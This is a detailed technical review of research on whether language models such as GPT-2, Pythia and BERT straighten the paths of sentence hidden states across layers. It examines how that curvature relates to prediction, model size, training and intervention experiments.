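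Straightening doesn't require attention either, since it also occurs in RWKV, which has none. This is consistent with attention's importance in GPT-2 XL, because both kinds of network need some way to bring in earlier text, and disabling attention in a transformer layer leaves that layer without one. All of these models combine information across tokens, so the comparison doesn't establish whether straightening depends on prediction or on this mixing.

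BERT is the most awkward case for the prediction hypothesis. Hosseini and Fedorenko found that curvature falls in the later layers of the 24-layer BERT-large. Google trained BERT to fill in words hidden at random places in a text, using the words on both sides, so it never had to predict what comes next from the past alone. If models straighten paths to extrapolate them forwards, it is not obvious why BERT would. Hosseini and Fedorenko report no untrained BERT for comparison, so the architecture remains a possible cause here.

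One could save the hypothesis by widening it to include interpolation, although the argument from vision was about extrapolation. Filling a gap is also a kind of prediction, and on a straight path with even steps, a missing point lies halfway between its neighbours. An alternative explanation is that training on any task that requires context makes neighbouring hidden states more alike, which straightens the paths. Hosseini and Fedorenko list the effect of other training objectives as an open question.

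Curvature rises in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, but Hosseini and Fedorenko describe only a fall in the later layers of BERT, which also has to turn hidden states into words. Either producing words doesn't bend the path in every model, or BERT does the conversion after the last layer they measured. The second explanation is possible because BERT applies an extra nonlinear transformation between its last layer and its word scores.

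The low point is not at the same depth in every model:

| Model | Number of layers | Training task | Where the path is straightest | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small version | 12 | Next token | Layers 7 and 8 | King and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Next token | Around layer 23 | King and colleagues |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | Next token | Middle of the network | King and colleagues |
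| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | Next token | Layers 15 to 25 | Hosseini and colleagues |
| BERT-large | 24 | Hidden words | Later layers | Hosseini and Fedorenko |

These studies use different texts, and King and colleagues average over three angles instead of whole sentences, so the depth at which curvature is lowest is easier to compare than the curvature in degrees. In the models trained to predict the next token, curvature is lowest between about a third and two thirds of the way through the layers.

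### Curvature and compression

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured curvature and several other properties in Pythia-410M, BERT-base and Mamba-370M, which, like RWKV, carries a running state forward instead of using attention. They used Wikipedia passages of at least 30 tokens and concluded that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence, whether text or pieces of an image, compresses its hidden states in the middle layers. BERT changes less from layer to layer.

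That conclusion seems to support the prediction hypothesis, but it rests mainly on a different measure, prompt entropy. This measures how evenly the hidden states of a text spread over different directions, and it is low when most of them lie along a few. Like the participation ratio, it doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so compression in the middle layers doesn't by itself imply straightening there.

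The account of Mamba is also inconsistent. One caption groups it with Pythia as having pronounced changes in the middle layers, but the main text describes its curves as flatter and more uniform, and another caption calls them more stable than Pythia's. For BERT, Skean and colleagues report more stable measures overall. This is compatible with the late fall in BERT-large, because they used the smaller version of BERT and longer texts, and a modest fall could still count as stable next to Pythia.

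Skean and colleagues measured the spread of the hidden states after each operation within a transformer layer. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts were only mildly compressed, and the spread dropped markedly when the model added them to the residual stream. Measuring curvature after each operation would show whether attention's output already follows a straight path, or whether the path straightens only when that output is added to the old hidden state. This would complement the removal experiment in GPT-2 XL, which identified the component responsible for the straightening but not the operation.

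Skean and colleagues also found that the middle layers are often the most useful for other purposes. They tested each layer's hidden states on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones, and some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. In Pythia-410M, layers with lower curvature tended to score higher. This fits the idea that straighter paths accompany better representations of text, but several other properties also correlated strongly with the scores. These properties all change most in the middle layers, so a correlation across the layers of one model can't separate them.

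### Newer models

The largest model in these comparisons is Gemma-2-27B, which Google released in 2024. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the Gemma 2 family. They also used the base version, so their results don't show whether the curve changes after further training for conversation or step-by-step reasoning.

Some studies with similar titles don't fill this gap. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), for example, also reports curvature by layer, but it follows a representation from layer to layer rather than a sentence from token to token, so its results don't belong in the table above.

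## The effect of model size and training

All five GPT-2 models that Hosseini and Fedorenko measured straighten sentence trajectories, and the larger models do so more. Training on more text also increases straightening, up to a point. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggested that straighter trajectories may be why larger models and models trained on more text predict better. But model size and training also change many other things, and most comparisons so far can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of straightening.

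### Five sizes of GPT-2

Hosseini and Fedorenko ran the same 8,408 sentences through five models of the GPT-2 type:

| Model | Weights (millions) | Layers | Numbers in each hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 82 | 6 | 768 |
| GPT-2 | 117 | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 | 24 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 | 36 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 48 | 1,600 |

The largest drop in average curvature from a model's first layer to any later layer grew roughly with the logarithm of the model's number of weights, so each doubling in size added about the same number of degrees to the drop.

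Comparing these five models isn't enough to identify which feature of a larger model produces the larger drop, because the features increase together. The logarithm of the number of weights has a correlation of 0.997 with the number of layers and 0.98 with the length of the hidden states. A drop that grows in proportion to depth would therefore fit the results about as well as one that grows with the logarithm of size.

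Depth could matter because a deeper model has more layers in which to straighten the path. In GPT-2 XL, curvature falls by ten degrees over about 20 layers, or half a degree per layer. At that rate, curvature would fall by at most 2.5° in DistilGPT2, which has five layers after the first, though the rate may differ between models.

The choice of reference layer may also exaggerate the trend. The first layer is one of six in DistilGPT2 but one of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and the measure leaves out any straightening in that layer. If small models do more of their straightening there, their measured drop in curvature will be too small. Each layer's curvature in degrees would settle this, but Hosseini and Fedorenko plot only the change in curvature for the five sizes.

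Hugging Face trained DistilGPT2 to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the 117-million-weight GPT-2, whereas OpenAI trained the other four models on text alone.

Skean and colleagues found a similar trend in the Pythia models, which weakens some of these objections. Among versions with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger ones had lower curvature on Wikipedia text. This comparison uses curvature itself, so it doesn't depend on a reference layer. Pythia's developers also trained every version on the same text in the same order.

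Two Pythia models can also help separate the effect of depth from that of size. The one with 410 million weights has 24 layers, while the one with 1 billion has only 16, with hidden states twice as long. If trajectories are straighter in the larger model even though it has fewer layers, depth can't fully explain the trend. Skean and colleagues describe the trend across the Pythia family but don't discuss this pair.

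### Four amounts of training text

Hosseini and Fedorenko trained four copies of the 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights, one each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, to vary the amount of text while keeping the model size fixed. A quarter of the text came from books and the rest from English Wikipedia. They trained each copy until it reached its lowest loss on the same held-out text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

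The copy trained on 1 million tokens barely straightened sentence trajectories, much like an untrained model. The drop in curvature was larger at 10 million tokens and larger again at 100 million, and the layer with the largest drop moved deeper into the network. At 1 billion tokens, the drop was about the same as at 100 million.

All four copies have the same depth and width, so neither can explain the differences between them. But the copies may have differed in the number of weight updates as well as the amount of text. Each update used 128 stretches of 1,024 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in all, so eight updates were enough to cover the smallest dataset. A model can go through its text many times, but with so little text it soon starts to memorise, and its loss on held-out text gets worse. The smallest copy may therefore have straightened little because training stopped after few updates,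 rather than because it saw too few sentences.

### Why absolute curvature keeps falling

The levelling-off after 100 million tokens appears only in the change in curvature from the first layer. The curvature of the straightest layer was lower at 1 billion tokens than at 100 million. As an invented example, suppose the average angle is 118° in the first layer and 112° in the straightest layer after 100 million tokens, and 116° and 110° after 1 billion. The change is 6° both times, although the path is straighter in both layers after 1 billion tokens.

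Trajectories can become straighter in the first layer because that layer is trained too. King and colleagues found that curvature fell in all layers of Pythia-2.8B as training went on, so the problem isn't limited to the small GPT-2 copies.

The change in curvature from the first layer is the right measure of what the rest of the network does to the path. But curvature in degrees is more relevant to the hypothesis that models extrapolate, because how well linear extrapolation works at a middle layer depends on the path at that layer, regardless of whether it became straight there or in the first layer. The chance angle of 120° is a better reference for this purpose because it stays fixed during training. Measured against 120°, straightening continues beyond 100 million tokens.

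This also affects the claim that straightening explains good prediction. Hosseini and Fedorenko don't list the losses of the four copies, but a model trained on a billion tokens should predict clearly better than one trained on 100 million. If it does, prediction improved while the change in curvature from the first layer stayed the same, so only absolute curvature could explain the improvement.

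### One model during its training

The four GPT-2 copies show the results of training on different amounts of text. To follow a single model as it learned, King and colleagues measured Pythia-2.8B before training and after 0.007%, 0.07%, 0.7%, 7% and 70% of its 300-billion-token training run.

During the first 0.07% of training (210 million tokens), curvature in every layer was about as high as in the token vectors that enter the network. By 0.7% (2.1 billion tokens), it had fallen markedly in the early and middle layers, and the link between curvature and the model's uncertainty about the next token had become much stronger. With more training, curvature came to be lowest in the middle of the network. By 70%, the pattern of curvature across layers closely resembled that of the finished model.

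The drop around 0.7% of training may have been less sudden than it looks. King and colleagues took no measurements between 0.07% and 0.7%, or about 100 and 1,000 updates, so the drop could have happened within a few updates or built up over hundreds. Pythia's developers also saved copies of the models after 128, 256 and 512 updates, and measuring these would show which it was.

Pythia-2.8B still had a flat curvature profile after 210 million training tokens, whereas the 12-layer GPT-2 reached its full drop in curvature with a dataset of only 100 million. The number of updates probably accounts for much of this difference. Pythia trained on about 2.1 million tokens per update, so it had made only 100 updates by then. GPT-2 needed about 760 updates for one pass through its dataset, and it could make more than one pass. The models also differ in size and other training settings, but the comparison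 suggests that the number of tokens alone is a poor guide to when straightening appears.

Skean and colleagues followed the smaller Pythia-410M through all 143,000 training updates. Its path also became straighter in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training. They relate this to the idea that early layers mainly turn raw tokens into a basic representation and then stay much the same, while the middle layers keep learning patterns that span more of the text. This fits the fall in all layers that King and colleagues report if most of the fall in the early layers happens near the start of training. In that case, the first layer would be a fairly steady reference late in training but not early on.

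### Does straightening improve prediction?

Because straightening and prediction improve together, Hosseini and Fedorenko suspect that straightening drives the improvement in prediction. In each of the comparisons above, however, something else changes along with the loss:

| Comparison | Depth and width | Training | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-2-type models | Vary | Different for DistilGPT2 | Varies | Larger drop in larger models |
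| Pythia, 14 million to 1 billion weights | Vary | Same text | Varies | Lower curvature in larger models |
| Four 12-layer GPT-2 copies | Same | Amount varies | Varies | Drop grows up to 100 million tokens |
| Pythia-2.8B during training | Same | Amount varies | Varies | Dip develops in the middle layers |

A larger or better-trained model may predict better because it makes more use of the preceding text. If this also straightens the sentence's trajectory, straightening and prediction accuracy would increase together without either causing the other.

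Comparing models of different sizes but equal loss would help separate the effect of size from the effect of prediction quality. A large Pythia model partway through training predicts as well as a smaller one at the end of training. If straightness depends only on how well a model predicts, the two should have about the same curvature in degrees. If the larger model's trajectories are straighter, some of that straightness comes from its size and does not improve its predictions.

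One could also hold depth constant and let the loss vary. The four GPT-2 copies come close to this comparison, and their results up to 100 million tokens support a link between straightening and prediction. The Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters would be another useful pair, since both have 24 layers.

Comparing models with equal loss could provide evidence against the claim that straighter trajectories cause better predictions, but it couldn't prove the claim. Even if the trajectories were equally straight, the straightness might be causing the good predictions or might be a side effect of good prediction.

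King and colleagues have come closest so far to a matched-loss comparison. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models with an added incentive for straighter or more bent paths, and the models ended up with different curvature but similar loss. Extra straightening therefore isn't enough to improve prediction in a model of this size. Models may still need some straightening to predict well, and ordinary training may already provide as much as they can use.

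### Training after the first stage

The GPT-2 and Pythia models in these comparisons learned only to predict text. Chatbot developers usually train a model further, first on examples of good responses (instruction tuning) and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct.

No published study seems to have compared sentence curvature in a base model with curvature in an instruction-tuned or reinforcement-trained version of the same model. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of fine-tuning. Hosseini and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-2-27B because earlier work had found that later training changes a model's hidden states.

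The closest evidence concerns other geometric measures. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows Meta's Llama-3.1-8B through three further stages of training: instruction tuning, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable answers. It uses RankMe, which estimates how many directions the hidden states effectively use. RankMe changed differently in each stage and rose steadily during training on preference pairs. But like the participation ratio, it ignores the order of the tokens.

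Skean and colleagues compared Llama3-8B with two versions that other researchers had adapted to represent whole texts for tasks such as search. They found that prompt entropy was higher than in the original model in one version and lower in the other, but described no effect on curvature. The adaptation also let tokens attend to later tokens, so a difference in curvature could have come from that change rather than from the extra training.

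There is almost as little evidence on training objectives other than next-token prediction. The main example among text models is BERT, which differs from GPT-2 in its training task and also in its attention, since BERT can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A better-controlled test would train two copies of the same network, with the same attention, one to predict the next token and the other on a different task.

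Reinforcement learning seems to be the later stage of training most likely to change curvature. In the Llama experiment, it appeared to narrow the range of the model's answers. After 2,400 updates, the model did better on competition mathematics than it had before reinforcement learning when given 16 attempts at each problem, but worse when given 256. If straighter paths still go with more confident predictions after reinforcement learning, as they do in base models, this stage should lower the curvature. Running the same sentences through the model before and after reinforcement learning would test this.

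## Whether predictable text follows straighter paths

If straight paths help a model predict, paths within a single model should also be straighter where the text is easier to predict. Hosseini and Fedorenko tested this on whole sentences, and King and colleagues on individual tokens. Both found the expected pattern in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but it was weak. Curvature accounts for about 4% of the variation in predictability between sentences, and about 2% of the variation in the model's uncertainty from one token to the next.

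### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word was, once it has appeared. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, −log₂ p, so it goes up by one bit each time the probability halves. Next-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the next token appears:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model's probabilities are right, entropy is the surprisal to expect on average.

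Suppose a model is given "She poured a cup of" and assigns "tea" a probability of 1/2, "coffee" 1/4, and "water" and "soup" 1/8 each. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. The surprisal is 1 bit if "tea" comes next and 3 bits if "soup" does. After "She opened the", the model might assign eight words a probability of 1/8 each. The entropy is then 3 bits, and so is the surprisal of whichever word comes next. "Soup" after "a cup of" has the same surprisal as any of these eight words, although the model's uncertainty beforehand was much lower.

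Entropy depends only on the text so far, so one can compare it with the path leading up to a prediction. Surprisal is measured for a word that is already part of the path, and that word's hidden state affects three of the angles. In an extreme case, an unexpected word lands very far from its neighbours in an unrelated direction, so the path reverses at that word (180°) and turns by about 90° at the words on either side, for a total of about 360°. Those three angles would normally total 330° in a sentence with an average angle of 110°, so one such word would raise the average of a ten-word sentence by almost 4°. This could create a link between surprisal and sentence curvature whether or not the model extrapolates.

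### Sentences with surprising words

Hosseini and Fedorenko averaged surprisal over the words in each of their 8,408 sentences. They based each word's probability on only the two words before it, using counts of word sequences in web text rather than GPT-2 XL. For example, the probability of "lazy" in "jumps over the lazy dog" is roughly the number of times "over the lazy" occurs divided by the number of times "over the" occurs.

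In the early layers of GPT-2 XL, average surprisal had almost no correlation with curvature. The correlation grew with depth and peaked at about 0.2 around layer 20, close to where the paths are straightest. Sentences with more surprising words tended to have more curved paths, as the hypothesis predicts.

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. Surprisal and curvature share 4% of their variation (0.2 squared). If both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the sentence with the higher surprisal in a random pair also has the more curved path about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

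The untrained GPT-2 XL showed a correlation only in the first layer. Learning can't explain that correlation, so it probably reflects something about the token sequences themselves, such as repeated words or sentence length. On a sample of 2,000 sentences, the trained versions of Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B and RWKV-169M also showed the correlation, but their untrained copies did not.

BERT-large, which was trained to fill in hidden words, also shows a correlation between predictability and straightness in its later layers, so the link may not depend on training to predict the next word.

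A sentence full of rare words has high surprisal in almost any order, so rarity alone could produce the correlation between surprisal and curvature. Hosseini and Fedorenko therefore repeated the analysis with the sentence's average word frequency and with syntactic surprisal, which uses a grammar whose rules have probabilities to measure how unexpected a word is given the sentence's structure so far. In the middle layers, curvature correlated less strongly with frequency than with either kind of surprisal.

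This suggests that context matters as well as the choice of words. But each measure was correlated with curvature separately, and three-word surprisal depends partly on word frequency. The comparison therefore doesn't show how strong the link between surprisal and curvature would be among sentences whose words are equally common.

Surprisal was estimated from word counts with a two-word context, which misses much of what GPT-2 XL can use. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the word "are" is improbable given only "the cabinet", but a model that uses "keys" should assign it a high probability. Counts are therefore a noisy substitute for the model's own surprisal, and the true link between surprisal and curvature may be stronger than 0.2. But the counts are independent of the network, so nothing peculiar to GPT-2 XL can affect both the surprisal and the curvature. Repeating the analysis with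 the model's own surprisal would take little extra computation, because the run that produces the hidden states also produces the probabilities.

Hosseini and Fedorenko report no control for sentence length. The first token's oversized hidden state can lower the average angle more in short sentences than in long ones. If short and long sentences also differ in average surprisal, this could strengthen the correlation between surprisal and angle or hide part of it. A comparison with the untrained model cannot rule this out because its first token has no oversized state.

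### Text that the model writes

A generation experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing two continuations of the same opening. Hosseini and Fedorenko took the 5,815 sentences in their collection with at least ten tokens and cut each off after the tenth. They then used GPT-2 XL to generate seven tokens from the first three of each sentence, always choosing the most probable token (greedy generation). They measured the curvature of the original and generated ten-token versions in the same model.

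Up to about layer 7, curvature changed similarly for both kinds of text. After that, it fell further for the model's own text, and the gap kept growing until around layer 20. Hosseini and Fedorenko report the same result in smaller models and with openings of other lengths. They consider this comparison "perhaps the most direct test" of the hypothesis. They reason that a model that predicts by extending a straight path should produce text with straight paths, whereas people also choose their words for reasons other than predictability.

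Both versions have ten tokens, so length can't cause the gap. The first token can't cause it directly either, because it is used only in the first angle, which is the same in both versions. That angle depends on the hidden states of the first three tokens, which the versions share. In GPT-2, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so these three states are identical and only the other seven angles can differ.

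The experiment does not separate who wrote the text from how predictable it is. Greedy generation picks the most probable token at every step, so the model's text is much more predictable to the model than most human text. If predictable text has a straighter path for any reason, the model's text will too. The experiment may therefore show the same link between predictability and straightness as the surprisal correlation, in a more extreme form.

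Comparing the model's text with equally predictable human text would help show whether the difference in curvature comes from predictability or from the model having written the text. One could also use the existing sentence pairs to compare the gap in curvature with the gap in the model's average surprisal. If the curvature gap shrinks to zero as the surprisal gap does, predictability alone explains the result. A curvature gap that remains at equal surprisal would be stronger evidence that the model favours straight paths.

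Greedy text also tends to repeat itself. In one published example, the model continues "He is a" with "very good player, he is a", while the human sentence goes on to mention "a young pup".

Repetition doesn't in itself straighten a path. If a text cycles through three tokens with fixed vectors, its path goes round a triangle, and the turns at the corners always average 120°, the same as for unrelated points. Any effect must therefore come from how the network processes repeated text. Skean and colleagues found one such effect in Pythia-410M. As they replaced more of the tokens in Wikipedia passages with repeats from the same passage, the hidden states in the middle layers came to lie along fewer directions. They measured this with prompt entropy, which ignores word order, so the result doesn't show whether the path also became straighter.

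Hosseini and Fedorenko checked whether their result depends on greedy generation by trying two other methods on 1,573 sentences:

| Method | How it chooses tokens | Main weakness as a control |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the most probable token at each step | Very predictable, often repetitive |
| Beam search | Looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability | Also very predictable and often repetitive |
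| Sampling | Draws at random from the 20 most probable tokens at each step | Never picks an unlikely token |

The model's text followed straighter paths than the human text with all three methods, for continuations of both 7 and 14 tokens. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference also appeared with sampling, where random choice breaks up many repetitions.

Predictability is harder to rule out, because sampling from the model's 20 most likely next words excludes less likely words that people sometimes use. Sampling from the full vocabulary would be a fairer test. If a model's probabilities are accurate on average, text sampled this way has about the same average surprisal as human text. If it still followed a straighter path than human text, average surprisal couldn't be the reason.

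### Uncertainty from one token to the next

King and colleagues looked for the link at individual tokens, using the model's own next-token entropy as the measure of uncertainty. For every token after the sixth, they compared this entropy with contextual curvature, the average of the last three angles before the prediction. These angles depend only on text the model has already processed, so an unexpected next word can't affect them.

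The researchers used GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on two sets of texts, the LAMBADA passages and 5,815 shorter sentences of 10 to 30 tokens. At each layer, they fitted a straight line that predicts entropy from curvature on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth. They repeated this until each tenth had served once as the test.

In the middle layers, entropy tended to be higher when recent bends were sharper. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, near the layers with the lowest average curvature. Even there, curvature accounted for roughly 2% of the variance in entropy, so predicting entropy from curvature would reduce the typical error by only about 1% compared with always guessing the average.

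King and colleagues call the correlations modest and note that curvature reduces a path through more than a thousand dimensions to one number. They give more weight to the pattern's consistency across layers, datasets and the two models. This consistency makes the link unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't make curvature any more informative about the next prediction.

Large hidden states or long steps might predict uncertainty as well as sharp bends do. King and colleagues tested this by averaging the lengths of the last three hidden states and, separately, of the last three steps. Both averages correlated with entropy more weakly than curvature did, or only later. At the straightest layers, curvature was the best predictor of the three. They conclude that curvature "uniquely captures" information about uncertainty in the middle layers, but a comparison with two other simple measures can't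 establish that. A linear predictor that uses the whole hidden state would be a more demanding comparison.

The model may be more certain after some common words than after rare ones, however straight the path is. To control for this, King and colleagues estimated how often the model produces each token by averaging its predictions over 1,000 short texts it had generated. They then predicted entropy from token frequency alone and from frequency and curvature together. They plotted the gain from adding curvature but didn't discuss its size.

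A small gain in correlation from adding curvature to frequency would not by itself show that frequency explains the link between curvature and entropy. Suppose frequency had a correlation of 0.30 with entropy, and curvature had a correlation of 0.15 with entropy but was uncorrelated with frequency. The combined correlation would be √(0.30² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.34. Adding curvature would raise the correlation by only about 0.04, even though frequency explained none of curvature's correlation with entropy.

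Curvature and entropy may rise together because both follow a surprise. An unexpected word that changes the direction of a sentence may bend the path and also make the next word hard to guess. Adding the surprisal of the last few tokens as a predictor would test this, but King and colleagues don't report such an analysis. They also don't report whether the link holds within passages or comes mainly from differences between them. Formulaic passages could have straighter paths and lower entropy throughout, even if curvature and entropy didn't vary together from one token to the next.

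Entropy is also an imperfect measure for testing the hypothesis because it measures uncertainty about the next token, while the hypothesis concerns uncertainty about the next hidden state. King and colleagues point out that two predictions can have the same entropy when one is split between "happy" and "glad" and the other between "happy" and "expired". If "happy" and "glad" lead to similar hidden states, the next point on the path is fairly predictable even though the next token isn't. A measure of how far apart the likely next states are would fit the hypothesis better, and its correlation with curvature might be higher than 0.15.

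### How the link develops in training

The link between curvature and entropy strengthened as the paths in Pythia-2.8B straightened, around 0.7% of the way through training, and it kept growing afterwards. By the last checkpoint that King and colleagues measured, the middle layers were the most informative. The links with vector length and step length were weaker or developed later.

The timing fits the idea that the model learns to use straight paths for prediction, but the link would be weak at the start of training in any case. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over some 50,000 tokens, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 15.6 bits in every context, which leaves little variation for curvature to predict. A model soon learns which tokens are common, but its entropy differs much between contexts only once it also uses the preceding text. That ability could produce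 the straightening and the variation in entropy at about the same time without either depending on the other. Timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so King and colleagues also changed the curvature directly and measured the effect on entropy.

### Do surprising words miss the extrapolated point?

Barenholtz wanted to explain human reading times, and compared surprisal with extrapolation error instead of curvature. This error is the distance between a word's actual position and the position extrapolated from the three preceding words. If extrapolation were central to prediction, surprising words should tend to have large errors.

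In ordinary text they hardly do. Across about 10,000 words of stories, extrapolation error in layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2 had a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal. This is the least favourable of the three results:

| Study | Unit | Measure of the path | Measure of predictability | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Fedorenko | Sentence | Average angle | Three-word surprisal from counts | About 0.2 | 4% |
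| King and colleagues | Token | Last three angles | Next-token entropy | About 0.15 | 2% |
| Barenholtz | Word | Extrapolation error | Surprisal from GPT-2 | 0.044 | 0.2% |

The differences between the rows partly reflect the methods. Averaging over a sentence cancels much of the noise at individual words, so sentence-level correlations tend to be higher. Extrapolation error also includes noise from the three preceding words. The extrapolation gives their states, from latest to earliest, weights of 4/3, 1/3 and −2/3. If successive states were unrelated and about equally spread out, the new word would contribute 1 unit to the average squared error, and the three earlier words would contribute (16 + 1 + 4) / 9 ≈ 2.33. About 70% of the error would then come from the earlier words, whose positions carry no information about the next word's surprisal.

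A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. But if GPT-2 relied heavily on this kind of extrapolation in layer 6, the error should predict surprisal better than it does. GPT-2 could still extrapolate in another layer, or in only a few of the 768 dimensions.

The effect is clearer in sentences designed to mislead the reader. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers don't expect "fell" because "raced" looks like the main verb. Adding words such as "that was" before "raced" prevents the misreading. Barenholtz used 24 sets of such sentences and found that extrapolation error at the critical word, such as "fell", was substantially higher in the misleading versions, at both layers tested and for every number of preceding words. An unexpected word can therefore lie far from the extrapolated line when the context strongly favours another reading, even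 though surprisal and extrapolation error are almost unrelated in ordinary stories.

### Straighter layers and text-embedding tasks

Skean and colleagues compared layers rather than texts, and linked lower curvature to better scores on 32 text-embedding tasks. These tasks involve sorting or comparing texts using a vector for each text. Ten involved classification, nine sentence similarity, six clustering, four ranking search results and three recognising matching pairs. On average, the best middle layer scored 2% to 16% higher than the last layer, depending on the model.

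The analysis of Pythia-410M related each layer's average task score to its curvature and several other properties, mainly using distance correlation. This statistic runs from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. Curvature was among the three properties most strongly related to the scores. The strongest was DiME, which measures how well a text's vector survives small spelling changes. Distance correlation has no sign, so two rank correlations were used to determine whether scores rise or fall with curvature. In BERT, the strongest relationships involved other properties.

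Curvature and task scores could correlate strongly across layers even if they were unrelated, because Pythia-410M has only 24 layers and both quantities change smoothly from one layer to the next. For example, two parabolas that peak at layers 12 and 15 of a 24-layer network have a Pearson correlation of 0.67. A strong correlation across layers is therefore much weaker evidence of a relationship than an equally strong correlation across thousands of independent sentences.

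The tasks also don't involve predicting the next token, so a layer could do well on them without the model using the shape of any path. A more informative test would hold the layer fixed and vary the text. If straightness itself improves a representation, texts with straighter paths in a given layer should get better task results than equally long and predictable texts with more curved paths.

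## What happens when the path is bent or straightened on purpose

In ordinary text, sharper bends go with more uncertain predictions, but surprising words could cause both. To test whether the bend itself affects the predictions, researchers have to change the curvature while keeping the text the same.

King and colleagues tried to bend or straighten the path by altering single hidden states in already trained models and by training new models with a penalty or a reward for curvature. Other researchers have trained networks to follow straighter paths for practical reasons, and their results help show what straightness is good for.

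### Nudging one hidden state

King and colleagues worked at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of Pythia-2.8B, in the middle layers where they suspected extrapolation might occur. For each token they analysed in the LAMBADA passages, they did the following:

1. Run the passage and record the contextual curvature at the chosen layer and the next-token entropy.
2. Add a small vector to the token's hidden state at that layer. The vector is one fifth as long as the step from this token to the next.
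3. Run the remaining layers, with the other hidden states at that layer unchanged, and record the new curvature and entropy.
4. Repeat with 300 different vectors, and correlate the changes in curvature with the changes in entropy.

They then averaged the correlations over tokens. The text is the same in all 300 runs, so differences between words can't produce the correlation. The researchers drew the vectors from five sets of directions:

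| Set of directions | Dimensions | Reliable link between curvature and entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole space | 1,600 or 2,560 | No |
| A random plane | 2 | No |
| The main directions in which hidden states vary across the data | 2 | No |
| The main directions of the passage's own steps | 2 | Yes |
| The plane of the last two steps | 2 | Yes, the strongest |

Nudges that bent the path more sharply tended to raise entropy, but only when they came from the path's own directions. The result was similar with 5 or 10 dimensions instead of 2, for the sets that allow it. The researchers show the average correlations in a bar chart but give no values in the text. The correlation of 0.15 that they do give is for unaltered text. The correlations also don't measure how many bits the entropy changed by.

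### What the comparison between directions can show

King and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions are robust to curvature changes outside the path. The geometry suggests a simpler explanation, that the first three sets of nudges show no link between curvature and predictions because they barely change the curvature.

Contextual curvature averages three angles, and the nudged state is the end point of the last one, so the nudge changes only that angle. The change depends almost entirely on the part of the nudge that lies in the plane of the last two steps. If those steps and the next one have equal length, a nudge within the plane can turn the last step by up to 11.5°, which changes the average by up to 3.8°. A nudge in a random direction of GPT-2 XL's 1,600-dimensional space lies almost wholly outside the plane and typically changes the average by about 0.1°.

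The effect on the correlation is easy to work out for small nudges, because both changes are then roughly proportional to the nudge δ:

ΔC ≈ c · δ and ΔH ≈ g · δ

Let c be the direction that bends the path fastest, and g the direction that raises entropy fastest. Over random nudges from the whole space, the correlation between the changes in curvature and entropy is the cosine of the angle between c and g. Over nudges from the plane, it is the cosine of the angle between c and the part of g that lies in the plane. Since c lies in the plane, the two correlations have the same sign, and the one in the plane is larger in magnitude. If g is spread evenly over all 1,600 dimensions, the ratio is √(1600/2), or about 28. A correlation of 0.5 in the plane would then correspond to about 0.02 in the whole space.

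The projections of c and g onto a random plane may point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The correlation for a single token can therefore be strong, but positive and negative correlations largely cancel when averaged over tokens. The lack of an average correlation in these sets is expected whether or not the model extrapolates.

The positive average in the plane of the last two steps is more informative because geometry doesn't guarantee it. If bending the path were unrelated to uncertainty, positive and negative correlations would cancel there too.

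King and colleagues tried to correct for differences in how much the five sets of nudges change the curvature. They reweighted the nudges so that curvature changes of each size would count about as much in every set as in the whole-space set, but they kept all weights between 1/10 and 10. On the estimate above, a typical nudge in the plane changes the curvature 28 times as much as one from the whole space, so it contributes about 800 times as much to the variance. Weights that differ by at most a factor of 100 can't cancel this, so the reweighted correlation in the plane would still come mainly from changes much larger than those in the whole-space set.

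### A change in the bend is also a change in content

Moving a hidden state changes the information it carries as well as the shape of the path. Call the last three states x₁, x₂ and x₃, and nudge x₃. If the two steps have equal length and meet at 110°, the direction that straightens the path fastest is

0.34x₃ + 0.66x₂ − x₁

A straightening nudge strengthens the hidden states of the two latest tokens and subtracts the hidden state of the token before them. The model might become more certain because the most recent words count for more, rather than because it extrapolates along a straighter line. Both explanations predict the positive correlation that King and colleagues found.

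King and colleagues moved only the last state, x₃, which changes both the angle at x₂ and the state from which the model computes its prediction. Moving x₁ to produce the same angle could separate the two effects, because it leaves x₃ untouched. Later layers can still access x₁ through attention, as they would need to if they extrapolated. If entropy responds to the angle, it should change in the same direction as before. If it responds only to the content of x₃, the effect should mostly disappear.

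The results at other layers also suggest that content matters. In the early layers, the link between curvature and entropy was weak for every set of directions. In the late layers of Pythia-2.8B it reversed, so entropy fell when nudges in the plane bent the path more sharply.

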